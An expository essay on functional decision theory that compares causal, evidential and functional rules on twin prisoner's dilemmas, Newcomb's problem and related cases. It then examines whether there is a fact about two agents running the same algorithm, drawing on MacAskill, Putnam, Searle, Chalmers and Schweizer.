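# Functional decision theory and the problem of knowing whether another agent runs the same algorithm

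## The twin prisoner's dilemma and three theories of choice

Decision theory is the study of how an agent with given beliefs and goals ought to choose. Its main rules give the same advice about ordinary choices, where an act matters only for its effects. They differ on a small family of problems in which another agent's behaviour matches one's own although neither agent influences the other. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) proposed a new rule for these problems in *Functional Decision Theory*. They argue that an agent should treat her decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and ask which output would have the best results. If the same function also determines what someone else does, she counts that person's behaviour among the results. The rule's advice therefore depends on who else runs the function and on whether she can know this.

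The standard case is a prisoner's dilemma against a psychological twin. In a prisoner's dilemma, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect without communicating. Each does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. In the twin version, the players also know that they reason alike and weigh the same considerations. They sit in separate rooms, and neither's choice can affect the other's. Yudkowsky and Soares set the payoffs as follows.

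| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | $1,000,000 each | agent $0, twin $1,001,000 |
| **Agent defects** | agent $1,001,000, twin $0 | $1,000 each |

The dollars stand for everything the agent cares about, so she has no separate wish to see her twin do well. The sums come from *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (Lewis 1979), in which each prisoner can take a visible thousand dollars or leave it, and leaving it gives the other prisoner a million.

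### How each theory reasons about the twin

Causal decision theory ranks acts by their effects. An agent who follows it reasons that her choice cannot affect what her twin does in the other room. If the twin cooperates with probability p, cooperating has an expected value of 1,000,000p dollars, and defecting has an expected value of 1,000,000p + 1,000 dollars. Defecting is worth $1,000 more for every value of p, so she defects. Her twin reasons the same way, and each of them leaves with $1,000.

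Arguments of this "whatever happens, I do better" kind are sound only when the act does not change how likely each possibility is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail, and concludes that he should not study. He has forgotten that studying raises his chance of passing. The causal theorist claims that the twin case differs from the exam because cooperating has no effect on the twin's choice.

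Evidential decision theory ranks acts by how good it would be to learn that one had performed them. Suppose the agent is 99 per cent confident that she and her twin will choose alike. If she cooperates, she can expect 0.99 × $1,000,000, or $990,000. If she defects, she can expect 0.99 × $1,000 plus 0.01 × $1,001,000, or $11,000. So she cooperates. She would do so even with much less confidence. Lewis worked out that the evidential calculation favours cooperating whenever the agent's average confidence in a match exceeds (1 + r)/2, where r is the ratio of the small prize to the large one. With these payoffs the threshold is 0.5005. Causal theorists accept the arithmetic but don't think it should guide the choice. They object that cooperating against a twin is, in the Encyclopedia's phrase, "auspicious but not efficacious", meaning that it is a sign of a good outcome but does nothing to produce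 one.

The follower of functional decision theory also cooperates, but she decides by considering how her own reasoning should end. Her twin is following the same reasoning, so if it ends in cooperation, both players cooperate and she receives $1,000,000. If it ends in defection, both defect and she receives $1,000. Her choice doesn't depend on kindness or on a belief that a signal passes between the rooms. She refuses to imagine her own reasoning coming out differently while her twin's identical reasoning stays the same. Evidential and functional agents therefore make the same choice against a twin, and it takes other problems to show that they follow different rules.

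### Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion

The physicist William Newcomb devised the best known of these problems, and Nozick (1969) first published it in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor who is right 99 per cent of the time has already made her prediction, and she put the million in the opaque box if and only if she predicted that the agent would take only that box. A causal theorist takes both boxes, since the choice can no longer affect their contents. An evidential theorist takes only the opaque box. So does a functional theorist, who reasons that so good a predictor must have an accurate model of the agent's decision function, which amounts to a twin of the agent. Philosophers still disagree about which choice is right.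 In a 2020 survey cited in Kris Yotam's wiki's *Newcomb's problem*, 39.0 per cent chose both boxes and 31.2 per cent chose one.

Lewis argued that the prisoner's dilemma is two Newcomb problems, one for each prisoner. The essential feature of Newcomb's problem is that the million depends on a process that could be used to predict the agent's choice and that the agent cannot influence. The decision-making of another person in the same situation is such a process, though it is only a rough guide to what the agent will choose.

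In the smoking lesion problem, an arterial lesion causes people to love smoking and, 99 per cent of the time, to develop a fatal cancer. People without the lesion get the cancer 1 per cent of the time, and smoking itself is harmless. The agent values smoking at $1,000 and escaping the cancer at $1,000,000, and she cannot tell whether she has the lesion. A causal theorist smokes. An evidential theorist, at least on the simplest version of the theory, abstains because smoking would be evidence of the lesion. A functional theorist smokes because the output of her decision function does not affect whether she gets cancer, so she holds her chance of cancer fixed when she imagines a different output.

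This last case is statistically identical to Newcomb's problem. Yudkowsky and Soares use the same probabilities for both and relabel the variables, so that the prediction becomes the cancer and taking both boxes becomes smoking. An evidential theorist can work from those probabilities alone, but a functional theorist also needs to know why the correlation holds, and in particular whether a shared function produces it. This is because she has to respect the correlation in Newcomb's problem and ignore it in the smoking case.

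The smoking lesion is a poor example, and even Yudkowsky and Soares advise philosophers to abandon it. Oddly, the agent must choose without knowing her own desires. An evidential theorist can also answer that an agent who notices her craving already has the bad news, so smoking gives her no further evidence of it. And in a population of evidential theorists, nobody would smoke, so there would be no correlation to worry about. The distinction between the two kinds of correlation still holds despite these faults, but it may be less sharp than the example suggests. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) lists problems that a viable theory should handle, including a variant in which the lesion affects the agent's decision rule. The cancer is then correlated with the procedure that makes the choice.

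### Function, algorithm and implementation

Two agents can "reason the same way" in several senses, which the example of sorting a list helps distinguish. A mathematical function is only a pairing of inputs with outputs. The sorting function pairs the list 3, 1, 2 with the list 1, 2, 3, and pairs every other list with its sorted version.

An algorithm is a particular step-by-step way of getting from the input to the output. Mergesort splits a list in half, sorts each half by the same method, and then merges the halves by repeatedly taking the smaller of the two front items. Quicksort picks one item, moves everything smaller in front of it and everything larger behind it, and then sorts each of the two parts in the same way. Mergesort and quicksort go through different steps but always return the same list, so they are different algorithms that compute the same function.

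*Galois Theory of Algorithms* (Yanofsky, 2010) uses this example and adds written programs as a further layer. Ann and Bob may each write a mergesort program, and the two programs will differ in detail even though the algorithm is the same.

An implementation is a physical process that carries out an algorithm. Ann's program running on a laptop is one, and a clerk who shuffles numbered cards according to her instructions is another. Lewis allowed for similar variety in replicas of himself, which could be an atom-for-atom duplicate, a pattern of bits in a computer, or a pattern of beads on an abacus. The abacus would replicate him only through what he called a "complicated isomorphism", which pairs states of the beads with states of the man.

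Two programs compute the same function exactly when they give the same output for every input. It is much harder to say when they run the same algorithm. Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers has one version that takes remainders and another that subtracts repeatedly, and whether these are one algorithm or two is debatable. *When are two algorithms the same?* (Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich, 2008) argues from such cases that no precise relation captures the everyday notion. Yanofsky largely accepts that where to draw the line is a matter of choice and studies the whole range of options, from counting every program as its own algorithm to counting all programs that compute the same function as one.

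Functional decision theory is named after the function, and Yudkowsky and Soares define two agents as linked when they compute the same function, but the wording elsewhere is looser. Their own twins share a "course of reasoning", which sounds more like an algorithm, and the Alignment Forum's page *Newcomb's Problem* states the principle behind this family of theories in terms of the output of one's "decision algorithm". In *I Want to Review FDT; Are my Criticisms Legitimate?* (2017), the pseudonymous LessWrong user DragonGod complained that the theory actually relies on agents having the same algorithm, and so misses agents that compute the same function with different algorithms, as mergesort and quicksort do. The post is only a plan for a critique and does not show where the theory relies on this. Stuart Armstrong replied in a comment that Soares would probably agree that a decision theory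 should recognise such agents.

This ambiguity affects who qualifies as a twin. A counterpart (the other player, whose choice may or may not match one's own) could reach her decisions by a completely different process and still be a twin if twins need only share a decision function, but not if they must share an algorithm. Sharing a function is still a strict requirement, because a decision function covers every combination of beliefs, goals and observations that an agent might have. Two players who both cooperate today may choose differently in another problem tomorrow, just as two programs can agree on every list of ten items and disagree on a list of eleven.

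### What the story takes for granted

The twin dilemma makes this look easy because it stipulates that the two agents are alike. In the version in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), an AI agent receives conclusive proof that its opponent is a perfect copy running the same decision-making algorithm. Without such proof, three questions have to be answered separately.

Regardless of whether anyone could know it, is there a fact about whether two agents run the same algorithm? For two copies of one program on identical machines, the answer seems to be clearly yes. For Lewis and his abacus it is less clear, because the beads count as reasoning only under a relabelling that someone has to supply, and under a different relabelling they might count as doing something else.

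If there is such a fact, an agent might try to discover it by watching what her counterpart does, reading its source code if it has any, or learning where it came from. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* identifies common origins as one way agents come to be alike, as when several AI systems are instances of the same base model or organisms share genes. A common origin makes similarity more likely but doesn't prove that two agents run the same algorithm. Yudkowsky and Soares give no procedure for finding out. Their theory takes as given a diagram of what would change if the agent's function had a different output, and they describe working out that structure from observation and experiment as perhaps the largest open problem the theory faces.

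One can believe that sameness of algorithm is real and easy to detect and still think it irrelevant to the choice. Lewis defects however alike the two players are. To an evidential theorist, likeness matters only because it affects the odds that the two choices match. With the payoffs above, she has reason enough to cooperate if she thinks a stranger is 51 per cent likely to choose as she does. A functional theorist told the same thing cannot yet say what she should do, because she also needs to know whether the stranger's choice comes from the same algorithm as hers.

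## The founders' view: a shared function ties choices together

Yudkowsky and Soares think two people's choices can be linked without any signal between them, because both choices can depend on the output of a function they both compute. They call this relation subjunctive dependence, and it has the role in their theory that causation has in causal decision theory. In *Cheating Death in Damascus* (*Journal of Philosophy*, 2020), Levinstein and Soares made the case again with examples they hoped would divide philosophers less than Newcomb's problem does.

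### Two calculators and a pink casing

Suppose two calculators on opposite sides of the globe are both computing 6288 + 1048. Someone who sees 7336 on one display can be fairly sure what the other shows, although neither machine affects the other and their designs may differ. They agree because they are computing the same sum. Yudkowsky and Soares say that when two physical systems compute the same function, the behaviour of both subjunctively depends on that function.

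Now suppose that a calculator in Paris is pink and that one in Tokyo happens to be pink too. The colours match, but if the owner in Paris had bought a green calculator, the one in Tokyo would still be pink. This is mere correlation. The displays are different: to imagine that 6288 + 1048 came to something else is to imagine both displays changing. (A fault in the Paris machine would change only one display, but then the machine would no longer be computing the sum correctly.)

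Yudkowsky and Soares argue that calculators can agree without a common cause. All calculators on Earth share some history, but calculators built by humans and by aliens on different sides of the universe would also agree if both species had discovered arithmetic independently. They treat causal dependence as a special case of subjunctive dependence. If a scribe copies down what the Paris calculator displays, the copy depends on the display both causally and subjunctively.

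The calculator example is persuasive partly because nobody doubts what a calculator computes. Its maker labelled the keys, and everyone reads the display the same way. A person's decision function has no labels, and a philosopher who thinks that what a system computes is a matter of interpretation will not accept the analogy.

### From the causal formula to the functional one

In every theory in this dispute, the agent imagines a scenario for each available act in which she performs it, works out how good that scenario would be on average, and picks the act with the best average. The theories differ in how she should construct the scenario.

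An evidential agent treats its act as evidence about the world. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the problem with a choice between a $1 bill and a $100 bill. On learning that someone took the $1, one might infer that she had a good reason, such as a stranger nearby who was paying $1,000 for $1 bills. But if she had taken the $1 in the situation as it actually was, she would have been poorer. Causal and functional theorists both want the agent to ask what would happen if it took the $1, rather than what one would infer from learning that it had.

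The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed a method for answering it. He draws a graph whose nodes are variables and whose arrows show which variables affect which. To find out what would happen if a variable took a certain value, one sets it to that value by hand, cuts the arrows leading into it, and recalculates whatever lies downstream. Everything else keeps its old probability. Pearl writes this operation as "do". With V for the value of the outcome and E for an average weighted by probability, the two theories give these rules:

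Causal: choose the act a that maximises E[V | do(ACT = a), OBS = x]

Functional: choose the act a that maximises E[V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a)]

| Term | In the causal formula | In the functional formula |
|---|---|---|
| P, the agent's probabilities | Cover events in the world | Also cover the outputs of functions, such as the value of 6288 + 1048 |
| G, the graph | Shows what causes what | Also shows what depends on the output of which function |
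| The variable she sets | ACT, her physical act | FDT(P, G, x), the output of her decision function |
| x, her observations | She updates on them and then sets ACT | They determine which output she sets |

Levinstein and Soares summarize the third row as "Intervene on your algorithm, not on your action." As Topper (2020) points out in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, the two theories agree when the act is the only thing that depends on the agent's decision function, because setting the function then has the same consequences as setting the act. They can disagree only when something else in the graph also depends on the function.

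The fourth row matters in a version of Newcomb's problem where both boxes are transparent. The predictor puts $1 million in the second box if and only if she expects the agent to leave the $1,000 behind on seeing that box full. A causal agent who sees a full box takes both boxes. A functional agent asks what her function should return for the input "full box". The predictor worked out the function's output for that same input before filling the box, so the functional agent leaves the $1,000 behind. Many people find this hard to accept. The example also shows that sharing a function ties two choices together only when the function receives the same input in both places, since a counterpart who has seen something different is computing its output for a different input.

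An agent could also set her own physical make-up, which lies between the physical act and the abstract function. The online essay *Decision theory* describes agents who do this by setting a node for their "innards". They take one box in Newcomb's problem because the predictor scanned those innards before filling the box. A twin in another room is a harder case for them, because changing the agent's innards would not change the twin's. A node for the computation itself can have arrows to both the agent's innards and the twin's.

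### How an agent can model her own output

The formula for functional decision theory looks circular because it defines the agent's choice using a variable that stands for that same choice, and the variable's name refers to the model that contains it.

The agent does not have to know her answer before working it out, because a variable can stand for a value that nobody has yet calculated. Someone who has not added 6288 and 1048 can still use a variable for the total and assign probabilities to several possible values. The agent does the same with her own output. She sets the variable to each option in turn, compares the results, and returns the option that did best. Setting the variable overrides any earlier guess about what she would choose, so the guess does not affect the comparison. By contrast, an evidential agent who is already certain that she will take both boxes cannot condition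 on taking one, so she takes both.

The second worry is that a model containing itself would have to be infinitely large. Yudkowsky and Soares answer it with a theorem that the logician Stephen Kleene published in 1938, which shows how to build a finite structure that contains an accurate representation of itself. Programmers call the technique quining and use it to write programs that print their own text. Such a program can contain a template of its text with a gap in it, and instructions to fill the gap with a quoted copy of the template. Running the program produces its full text, even though no part of it stores a complete copy.

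### Newcomb's problem, arrow by arrow

Yudkowsky and Soares work through Newcomb's problem with three agents, Eve, Carl and Fiona, who follow evidential, causal and functional decision theory respectively. In Carl's causal graph, arrows run from his predisposition to both his act and the prediction. The prediction determines whether the opaque box is full, and the act and the box together determine his winnings. When Carl evaluates an act, he cuts the arrow from his predisposition to that act, so changing the act doesn't change what is in the box. Taking both boxes therefore looks $1,000 better to him, however likely he thinks it is that the opaque box is full.

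Fiona's graph has almost the same shape, but a node for the output of her decision function stands where Carl has his predisposition, and that is the node she sets. Arrows run from it to her act and to the prediction, so both change together. If she sets the output to "one box", the opaque box is full with probability 0.99, and she expects 0.99 × $1,000,000, or $990,000. If she sets it to "two boxes", the opaque box is full with probability 0.01, and she expects 0.01 × $1,001,000 plus 0.99 × $1,000, or $11,000. She takes one box. (Eve conditions on the same 99 per cent and should get the same totals. The paper prints $999,000 for her one-boxing, which looks like a slip.)

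Fiona takes only one box because her graph has an arrow from her function to the prediction. Without it, the opaque box would have the same chance of being full in both of her imagined scenarios, and she would take both boxes, as Carl does. Levinstein and Soares describe a case in which 99 per cent of blue-eyed people take two boxes, the agent has blue eyes, and the predictor looks only at eye colour. The agent's function doesn't influence her eye colour, so her graph has no arrow from her function to the prediction, and she takes both boxes.

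Fiona's reasoning faces two objections. The first is that if she knows she is the kind of agent who takes one box, she must be almost sure that the million is there, so she should take the extra thousand as well. She replies that she would take both boxes only if her function returned "two boxes" on this input, in which case the predictor would probably have left out the million. The second is Carl's argument that taking both boxes is better whatever the box contains. Yudkowsky and Soares compare his reasoning to imagining that a working calculator displays 3159 for 6288 + 1048 while the sum remains 7336. A causal theorist will say that this comparison assumes the point in dispute, since Carl doesn't deny that the predictor is reliable, only that this reliability should guide his choice. Yudkowsky and Soares partly concede this. They say that every way of constructing hypothetical scenarios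 has its own notion of which act is better "whatever happens", so neither side can treat such arguments as neutral, and they prefer to compare how well the agents do.

### Where the two rivals lose money

On that measure, the founders' best example against evidential decision theory is a blackmail letter. An agent has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor who knows the truth writes to her, stating that it sent the letter if and only if either there are no termites and she will pay $1,000 on receiving it, or there are termites and she will not pay. An evidential agent who receives the letter pays, because paying would prove that her house has no termites.

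In the functional agent's model, her function affects whether the letter arrives but not whether there are termites. Soares sets out her comparison in *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent*, an exchange with an anonymous commenter published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which supported the work on the theory. If her function returns "pay", she loses $1,000,000 in the cases with termites, where no letter comes, and $1,000 in the cases without. If it returns "refuse", she loses $1,000,000 in the cases with termites and nothing in the others. Refusing is better unless termites are certain. This example is much cleaner than the smoking lesion because the agent knows her own desires and the evidential theorist cannot appeal to a telltale craving.

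Levinstein and Soares argue against causal decision theory with a story in which Death tells an agent that he is coming for her tomorrow. He has already chosen between Damascus and Aleppo, he predicts her perfectly, and she dies only if they end up in the same city. She values her life at $1,000. In a variant by the philosopher Arif Ahmed, travel is free and she can buy, for $1, a coin whose toss even Death cannot predict. The coin would raise her chance of survival from zero to one half. Yet on the leading versions of causal decision theory, she declines it. She treats Death's location as fixed when she compares the cities, so at least one city always seems to give her an even chance of survival or better. She therefore values going to that city at $500 or more, and using the coin at only $499.

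Levinstein and Soares allow that some other version of the causal theory might buy the coin, so they add a third destination, Mount Olympus. Dying there is worth $500 on balance, because the dead get to talk with the gods, while surviving there is worth minus $1 after the cost of the climb. Wherever Death is, Damascus and Aleppo each pay more than Olympus, so every standard causal theory rules out the climb. But Death is always in the same place as the agent, so she can only receive $0 in Damascus, $0 in Aleppo or $500 on Olympus, and the functional agent therefore climbs.

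These are strong cases for anyone who judges a theory by how its followers fare. But the reader knows from each story what depends on what, including that Death's prediction depends on the agent's decision function and that the presence of termites does not.

### Predictors that hold only a model of the agent

Because Newcomb's predictor does not compute the agent's function outright, as a twin does, Yudkowsky and Soares have to extend the idea to cover her. They suppose that she has built a representation of the agent, such as a mental picture, notes on scratch paper or a computer simulation, and bases her prediction on it. If the agent is deterministic and the representation is perfect, it always returns what the agent returns, so the agent in effect has a twin inside the predictor's mind.

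If the model is imperfect or the agent is partly random, the tie weakens but does not vanish. Even though a cosmic ray might strike one of the calculators, its display would still be a good guide to the other's. Fiona's graph has a separate variable for errors, so that the prediction matches her function's output with probability 0.99. Taking one box has the higher expected payoff whenever the accuracy is above 0.5005, which is also Lewis's threshold for the evidential agent. But Fiona can count only the accuracy that comes from the prediction's dependence on her function. The eye-colour predictor could be right 99 per cent of the time and Fiona would still take both boxes, because its predictions don't depend on what her function returns.

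Levinstein and Soares extend the relation further by suggesting that Death might run no model of the agent and simply look up her location in an appointment book. If she thinks the book reliably predicts where she will be, then on their view the entry depends on her decision function, since it is "Damascus" because her function returns "stay". A book does not compute anything, so the definition taken from the calculators no longer covers the case. The remaining link is that the function's output explains the entry. That is enough to distinguish the book from the eye-colour predictor, but this dependence is much harder to check. Either could have a record of correct predictions, so the agent has to know why the predictions are correct.

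Near-copies raise a similar problem. Levinstein and Soares describe the twin as running "a close approximation" of the agent's algorithm, and they admit that a theory of functional similarity does not yet exist. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Computer Scientists*, which presents the wider family of theories that includes functional decision theory, applies the same idea to elections. If a voter belongs to a large group of people whose decision algorithms resemble hers, she should ask whether it is worthwhile for the whole group to vote. Arbital does not specify how much resemblance this requires.

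In the exchange that MIRI published, the commenter proposed a way to define similarity between agents precisely. Two agents might draw their acts at random from distributions that share some parameters, while other parameters depend on what each agent has learned since they diverged. Soares thought this was general enough if the distributions could be any that a computer program can generate. He added that agents who model each other can fall into endless loops, and that a construction called reflective oracles lets them reach stable beliefs. But the paper he cited for this covers only causal agents, partly because nobody had a general method for computing what would follow if a function returned a different output.

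### The graph is an input

Functional decision theory represents whether two agents run the same algorithm only in the graph G. Yudkowsky and Soares first write their formula without the graph, using an operator that would take any logical sentence, true or false, and return the agent's probabilities supposing that sentence were true. Such an operator would determine which predictions and which twins' choices change with the agent's output. They do not know how to define one, so they require that the agent be given the structure of logical dependence, as a causal agent is given her causal graph. An arrow from her function to a counterpart's choice means that the choice depends on the function, and the formula assumes that the arrow is correct.

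Topper applies this to a prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets 7 if both cooperate and 4 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 10 and the other player gets 1. If both acts depend on one function node, the agent compares 7 with 4 and cooperates. Under the same payoffs and rules, she defects if no arrow runs from her function to the opponent's act, because defecting gets her 3 more whatever the opponent does.

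Sometimes the description of a case does not determine which arrows belong in the graph, and then functional decision theory gives no advice. In Murder Lesion, an agent is deciding whether to shoot a tyrant. A fifth of the population has a brain lesion that makes people both more willing to shoot and certain to miss. A causal decision theorist can draw a graph from this description. Levinstein and Soares find the description incomplete, because the lesion cannot change what a fixed function returns for a given input, and the description leaves out how the lesion and the function together produce the act. They fill in the missing details one way and conclude that the agent should shoot, but they grant that with other details a different answer can be correct.

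An agent who is unsure of the graph can still use the theory if she has probabilities for the candidates. Levinstein and Soares give a general formula that averages each act's value across the possible graphs, weighted by how likely she thinks each graph is. In the twin dilemma with million-dollar payoffs, let g be her probability that the other player's choice depends on her own function, and suppose that otherwise the two choices are independent. Cooperating gains her $999,000 if there is a shared function and costs her $1,000 if there is not, so she should cooperate whenever g is above one in a thousand. With Topper's payoffs, cooperating gains her 3 if there is a shared function and loses her 3 if there is not, so g has to be above one half.

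The first of these figures agrees with Lewis's. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance of a shared function, and otherwise an even chance of matching by luck, the choices match 50.05 per cent of the time. Evidential and functional agents therefore differ only over matches that come from something other than a shared function or luck. When the stakes are lopsided, a functional agent can act on a small chance that the other agent shares her function, without proof. She still needs some basis for putting g at one in a hundred rather than one in a million, and the formula does not supply one.

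### The authors on the gap

Yudkowsky and Soares say that their formula for functional decision theory "rests on shakier philosophical foundations" than the formula for causal decision theory. Causal theorists also take their graph as given, but Pearl has explained how to infer causal structure from observation and experiment. No comparable account exists for noncausal kinds of subjunctive dependence, and Yudkowsky and Soares are not sure that Pearl's framework can accommodate one. They call finding such an account perhaps the largest open problem in the study of their theory. Topper, who is sympathetic to the theory, says it is the largest.

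Levinstein and Soares are slightly more hopeful. They remark in a note that an agent can partly infer such dependencies from her conditional probabilities. Those probabilities aren't always enough, because Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion can have identical probabilities but different graphs. Experiments are limited too, since nobody can make a function return a different output and observe what else changes.

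That obstacle comes from the logic of the theory. If a function returns "cooperate" on some input, it does so necessarily, just as 6288 + 1048 necessarily equals 7336. To weigh defecting, the agent therefore has to suppose something impossible. Philosophers call a conditional with an impossible "if" part a counterpossible, and they have no agreed account of which counterpossibles are true. Yudkowsky and Soares show that the agent can't avoid counterpossibles by asking what would happen if she used a different function. The predictor modelled the function she actually has, so she would have to imagine the predictor treating that function as if it behaved like the substitute, which is the same impossible supposition.

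They nevertheless describe the difficulty as "technical rather than philosophical". Mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. People also notice when someone is predicting them and take it into account. The agent doesn't need a theory of every impossible supposition, only answers to questions such as how this predictor's prediction would change if her function returned something else. Soares adds in the MIRI exchange that any deterministic agent who compares options imagines impossibilities, because she will take only one of them. He thinks the theories disagree about which impossibilities to imagine, and that a causal agent who imagines escaping an infallible Death is imagining the wrong ones.

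This is a good reply to anyone who rejects the theory only because it involves impossible suppositions, but it helps less with the problem of identifying a twin. A mathematician who supposes the conjecture false works out what follows within mathematics. She does not have to decide which brains or machines are computing a given function, and being good at the first task does not show that someone would be good at the second.

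Yudkowsky and Soares say in a footnote that they are agnostic about the metaphysical status of computations, universals and the like, and that they speak only for simplicity of a logical object that several agents implement. They can be neutral about whether functions exist in the way that tables do, since the answer doesn't change Fiona's calculation. It is harder for them to be neutral about which physical systems compute which functions, because drawing an arrow from her function to a twin's choice means assuming that the twin computes that function.

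## The sceptical view: there is no fact about which algorithm a process runs

An arrow from an agent's function to her twin's choice can be correct or mistaken only if there is a fact about what the twin computes. The philosopher William MacAskill denies that there is such a fact in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019). He argues that nothing in two physical processes settles whether they run the same algorithm, so nothing settles which correlations an agent following functional decision theory should respect. On this view, an agent could know every physical detail of her twin and still be unable to confirm that they share an algorithm, because there is no fact about whether they do.

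### The calculator with the extra minus sign

MacAskill imagines an ordinary calculator and one from a foreign land. The foreign one is identical except that its display shows a minus sign whenever the ordinary one would not, and omits it whenever the ordinary one would show it. When someone enters 6288 + 1048, the ordinary calculator displays 7336 and the foreign one displays –7336.

The people of the foreign land might use the minus sign in the usual way. Their calculator then adds the two numbers and returns the negative of the sum, which is a different algorithm from the ordinary one. But they might instead write positive numbers with a minus sign and negative numbers without one. Then –7336 is how they write 7336, and the two calculators run the same algorithm. The foreign machine has the same wiring in both cases, and only its users' notation differs. MacAskill concludes that there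 is no deeper fact about whether the calculators "really" run the same algorithm. He thinks that, in general, a physical process implements a particular algorithm only relative to some interpretation of its inputs and outputs.

MacAskill then applies this to Newcomb's problem. A predictor who simulates the agent gets some physical result, such as a pattern on a screen, which she reads as "one box" or "two boxes". Functional decision theory recommends taking one box if the simulation is interpreted as running the agent's algorithm, and both boxes if it is interpreted as running a different one. MacAskill regards the choice of interpretation as arbitrary, so he thinks the theory gives no determinate advice even when the predictor runs a simulation. He expects the same problem for any looser standard, such as running a similar algorithm.

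Yudkowsky and Soares require agents to share only a function, not an algorithm, but the foreign calculator is still a problem for their view, because its output depends on which of the two readings we use.

### How a cup of tea can run a program

Philosophers of mind made a similar argument before MacAskill. Many philosophers and cognitive scientists hold that thinking is a kind of computation, and that anything performing the right computation would think. Hilary Putnam and John Searle attacked this view by arguing that almost any object performs almost any computation. Schweizer's *Algorithms Implemented in Space and Time* traces such arguments to what he calls the simple mapping account. On this account, a physical system performs a computation if its physical states can be mapped to the computation's states so that each physical change matches a step of the computation.

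The standard is very easy to meet. Take a machine that switches between two states, A and B, every minute, and compare it with a cup of tea cooling on a table.

| Minute | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature of the tea (°C) | 90 | 84 | 79 | 75 | 72 |
| State of the machine | A | B | A | B | A |

Let "the tea is in state A" mean that its temperature is 90, 79 or 72 degrees, and let "the tea is in state B" mean that its temperature is 84 or 75 degrees. Every minute the tea passes from one group of temperatures to the other, so under this mapping it runs the machine. Grouping the temperatures differently would make the tea run the sequence A, A, B, B, A instead. The method works because the tea never returns to an earlier temperature, so no temperature needs two labels.

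Putnam used this kind of grouping in a proof that every open physical system (one exposed to outside influences) realises every finite automaton (a machine with a limited number of states). Searle claimed that the molecules in his wall could count as running WordStar, an early word processor. With enough labels, the states of a cooling cup of tea could also match each step of a person's deliberation about a prisoner's dilemma, ending with her decision to cooperate. Other labels would make the same states match a deliberation that ends in defection.

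If functional decision theory relied on the simple mapping account, it would imply that every agent computes the same function as ordinary objects such as furniture. Schweizer accepts the account, but he doesn't think such extreme cases are needed to show that computation is not an intrinsic property of a device. In his view, it is enough that one device has two equally good interpretations, as MacAskill's foreign calculator does.

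### Chalmers's reply: what would have happened otherwise

David Chalmers replied to Putnam and Searle that matching a single run of a machine is not enough to implement it. A machine's rules cover every state it could be in and every input it could receive. An object implements the machine only if each of its states reliably causes the next, and if it would also have made the right transitions from the states and inputs that did not occur in that run.

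We can see what this excludes by replacing the two-state machine with a lamp that has a button. A press turns the lamp on if it is off and off if it is on. Without a press, it stays as it is. If a tap on the teacup counts as a press, and someone taps during the first, third and fourth minutes, a lamp that starts off would go on, stay on, go off and go on again. The tea matches this sequence if 90 and 75 degrees are grouped as off, and 84, 79 and 72 degrees as on.

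Suppose nobody had tapped in the first minute. The lamp would have stayed off, but the tea would still have cooled to 84 degrees, which the mapping counts as on, so the tea does not implement the lamp. For the same reason, Searle's wall does not run WordStar. Nothing a typist might do to the wall would reliably produce the right changes.

Schweizer finds the causal part of this requirement too strict. When a person computes with pencil and paper, one line of symbols doesn't cause the next, yet this is a textbook example of computing. He also imagines someone who follows each rule only if a coin lands heads. If the coin lands heads every time and she reaches the right answer, he says, she has performed the computation, even though no regularity guaranteed that she would.

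Schweizer may be right about how to use the word "computation", but a functional agent has good reason to prefer the stricter standard. She wants to know what her counterpart would do if their function returned something else, and she can't learn that from a lucky match on one run. Suppose a counterpart follows the agent's procedure only when ten coins in a row land heads, and otherwise chooses independently. The agent's function then determines the counterpart's choice in about one case in 1,024. In the twin dilemma with million-dollar payoffs, this is slightly below the one-in-a-thousand chance at which cooperating becomes worthwhile.

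Chalmers's requirement still admits some strange implementations. A strip of paper that gains one mark for every press of the lamp's button meets it if an odd number of marks counts as "on" and an even number as "off". The strip gets the right label however many times the button is pressed, although the person who applies the label does all the counting. Chalmers recognised that machines with simple states are too easy to implement in this way, so he required more for machines with complex states. Each of the many parts of a complex state must correspond to a separate part of the object, and the object's parts must influence one another in the same pattern. This is very hard to satisfy for a computation as complex as a human decision.

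Even a perfect implementation can be interpreted in two ways, though. Schweizer mentions a machine that computes "or" under one assignment of the symbols 0 and 1, but computes "and" if the symbols are swapped. The same can be true of a circuit with two input wires and one output wire, each at high or low voltage.

| Input wires | Output wire | If high means 1 | If low means 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| low, low | low | 0 or 0 = 0 | 1 and 1 = 1 |
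| low, high | high | 0 or 1 = 1 | 1 and 0 = 0 |
| high, low | high | 1 or 0 = 1 | 0 and 1 = 0 |
| high, high | high | 1 or 1 = 1 | 0 and 0 = 0 |

Both readings are correct for every possible input, so asking what the circuit would have done with a different input cannot decide between them. The same is true of the foreign calculator, because each reading of its minus sign fits every sum that anyone could enter. Chalmers's reply therefore answers the examples of the tea and the wall, but not MacAskill's own example of the calculator.

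### What one display reveals about the other

Defenders of functional decision theory mostly answer that the meaning of the sign makes no difference. One commenter on MacAskill's critique called the two calculators "clearly isomorphic", meaning that they match once the outputs are relabelled. The commenter gave the example of an agent whose simulation answers in French. She can still compare the outcome in which she says "one box" and it says "une boîte" with the outcome in which she says "two boxes" and it says "deux boîtes".

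The dispute revived in June 2026, when the blogger Bentham's Bulldog quoted the calculator example at length in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026). A commenter replied that the calculators do run the same algorithm, because knowing what one displays helps a person work out what the other displays. Bentham's Bulldog had once counted Levinstein as an academic who accepted the theory, but a correction explains that Levinstein doesn't accept it, though he helped argue for it.

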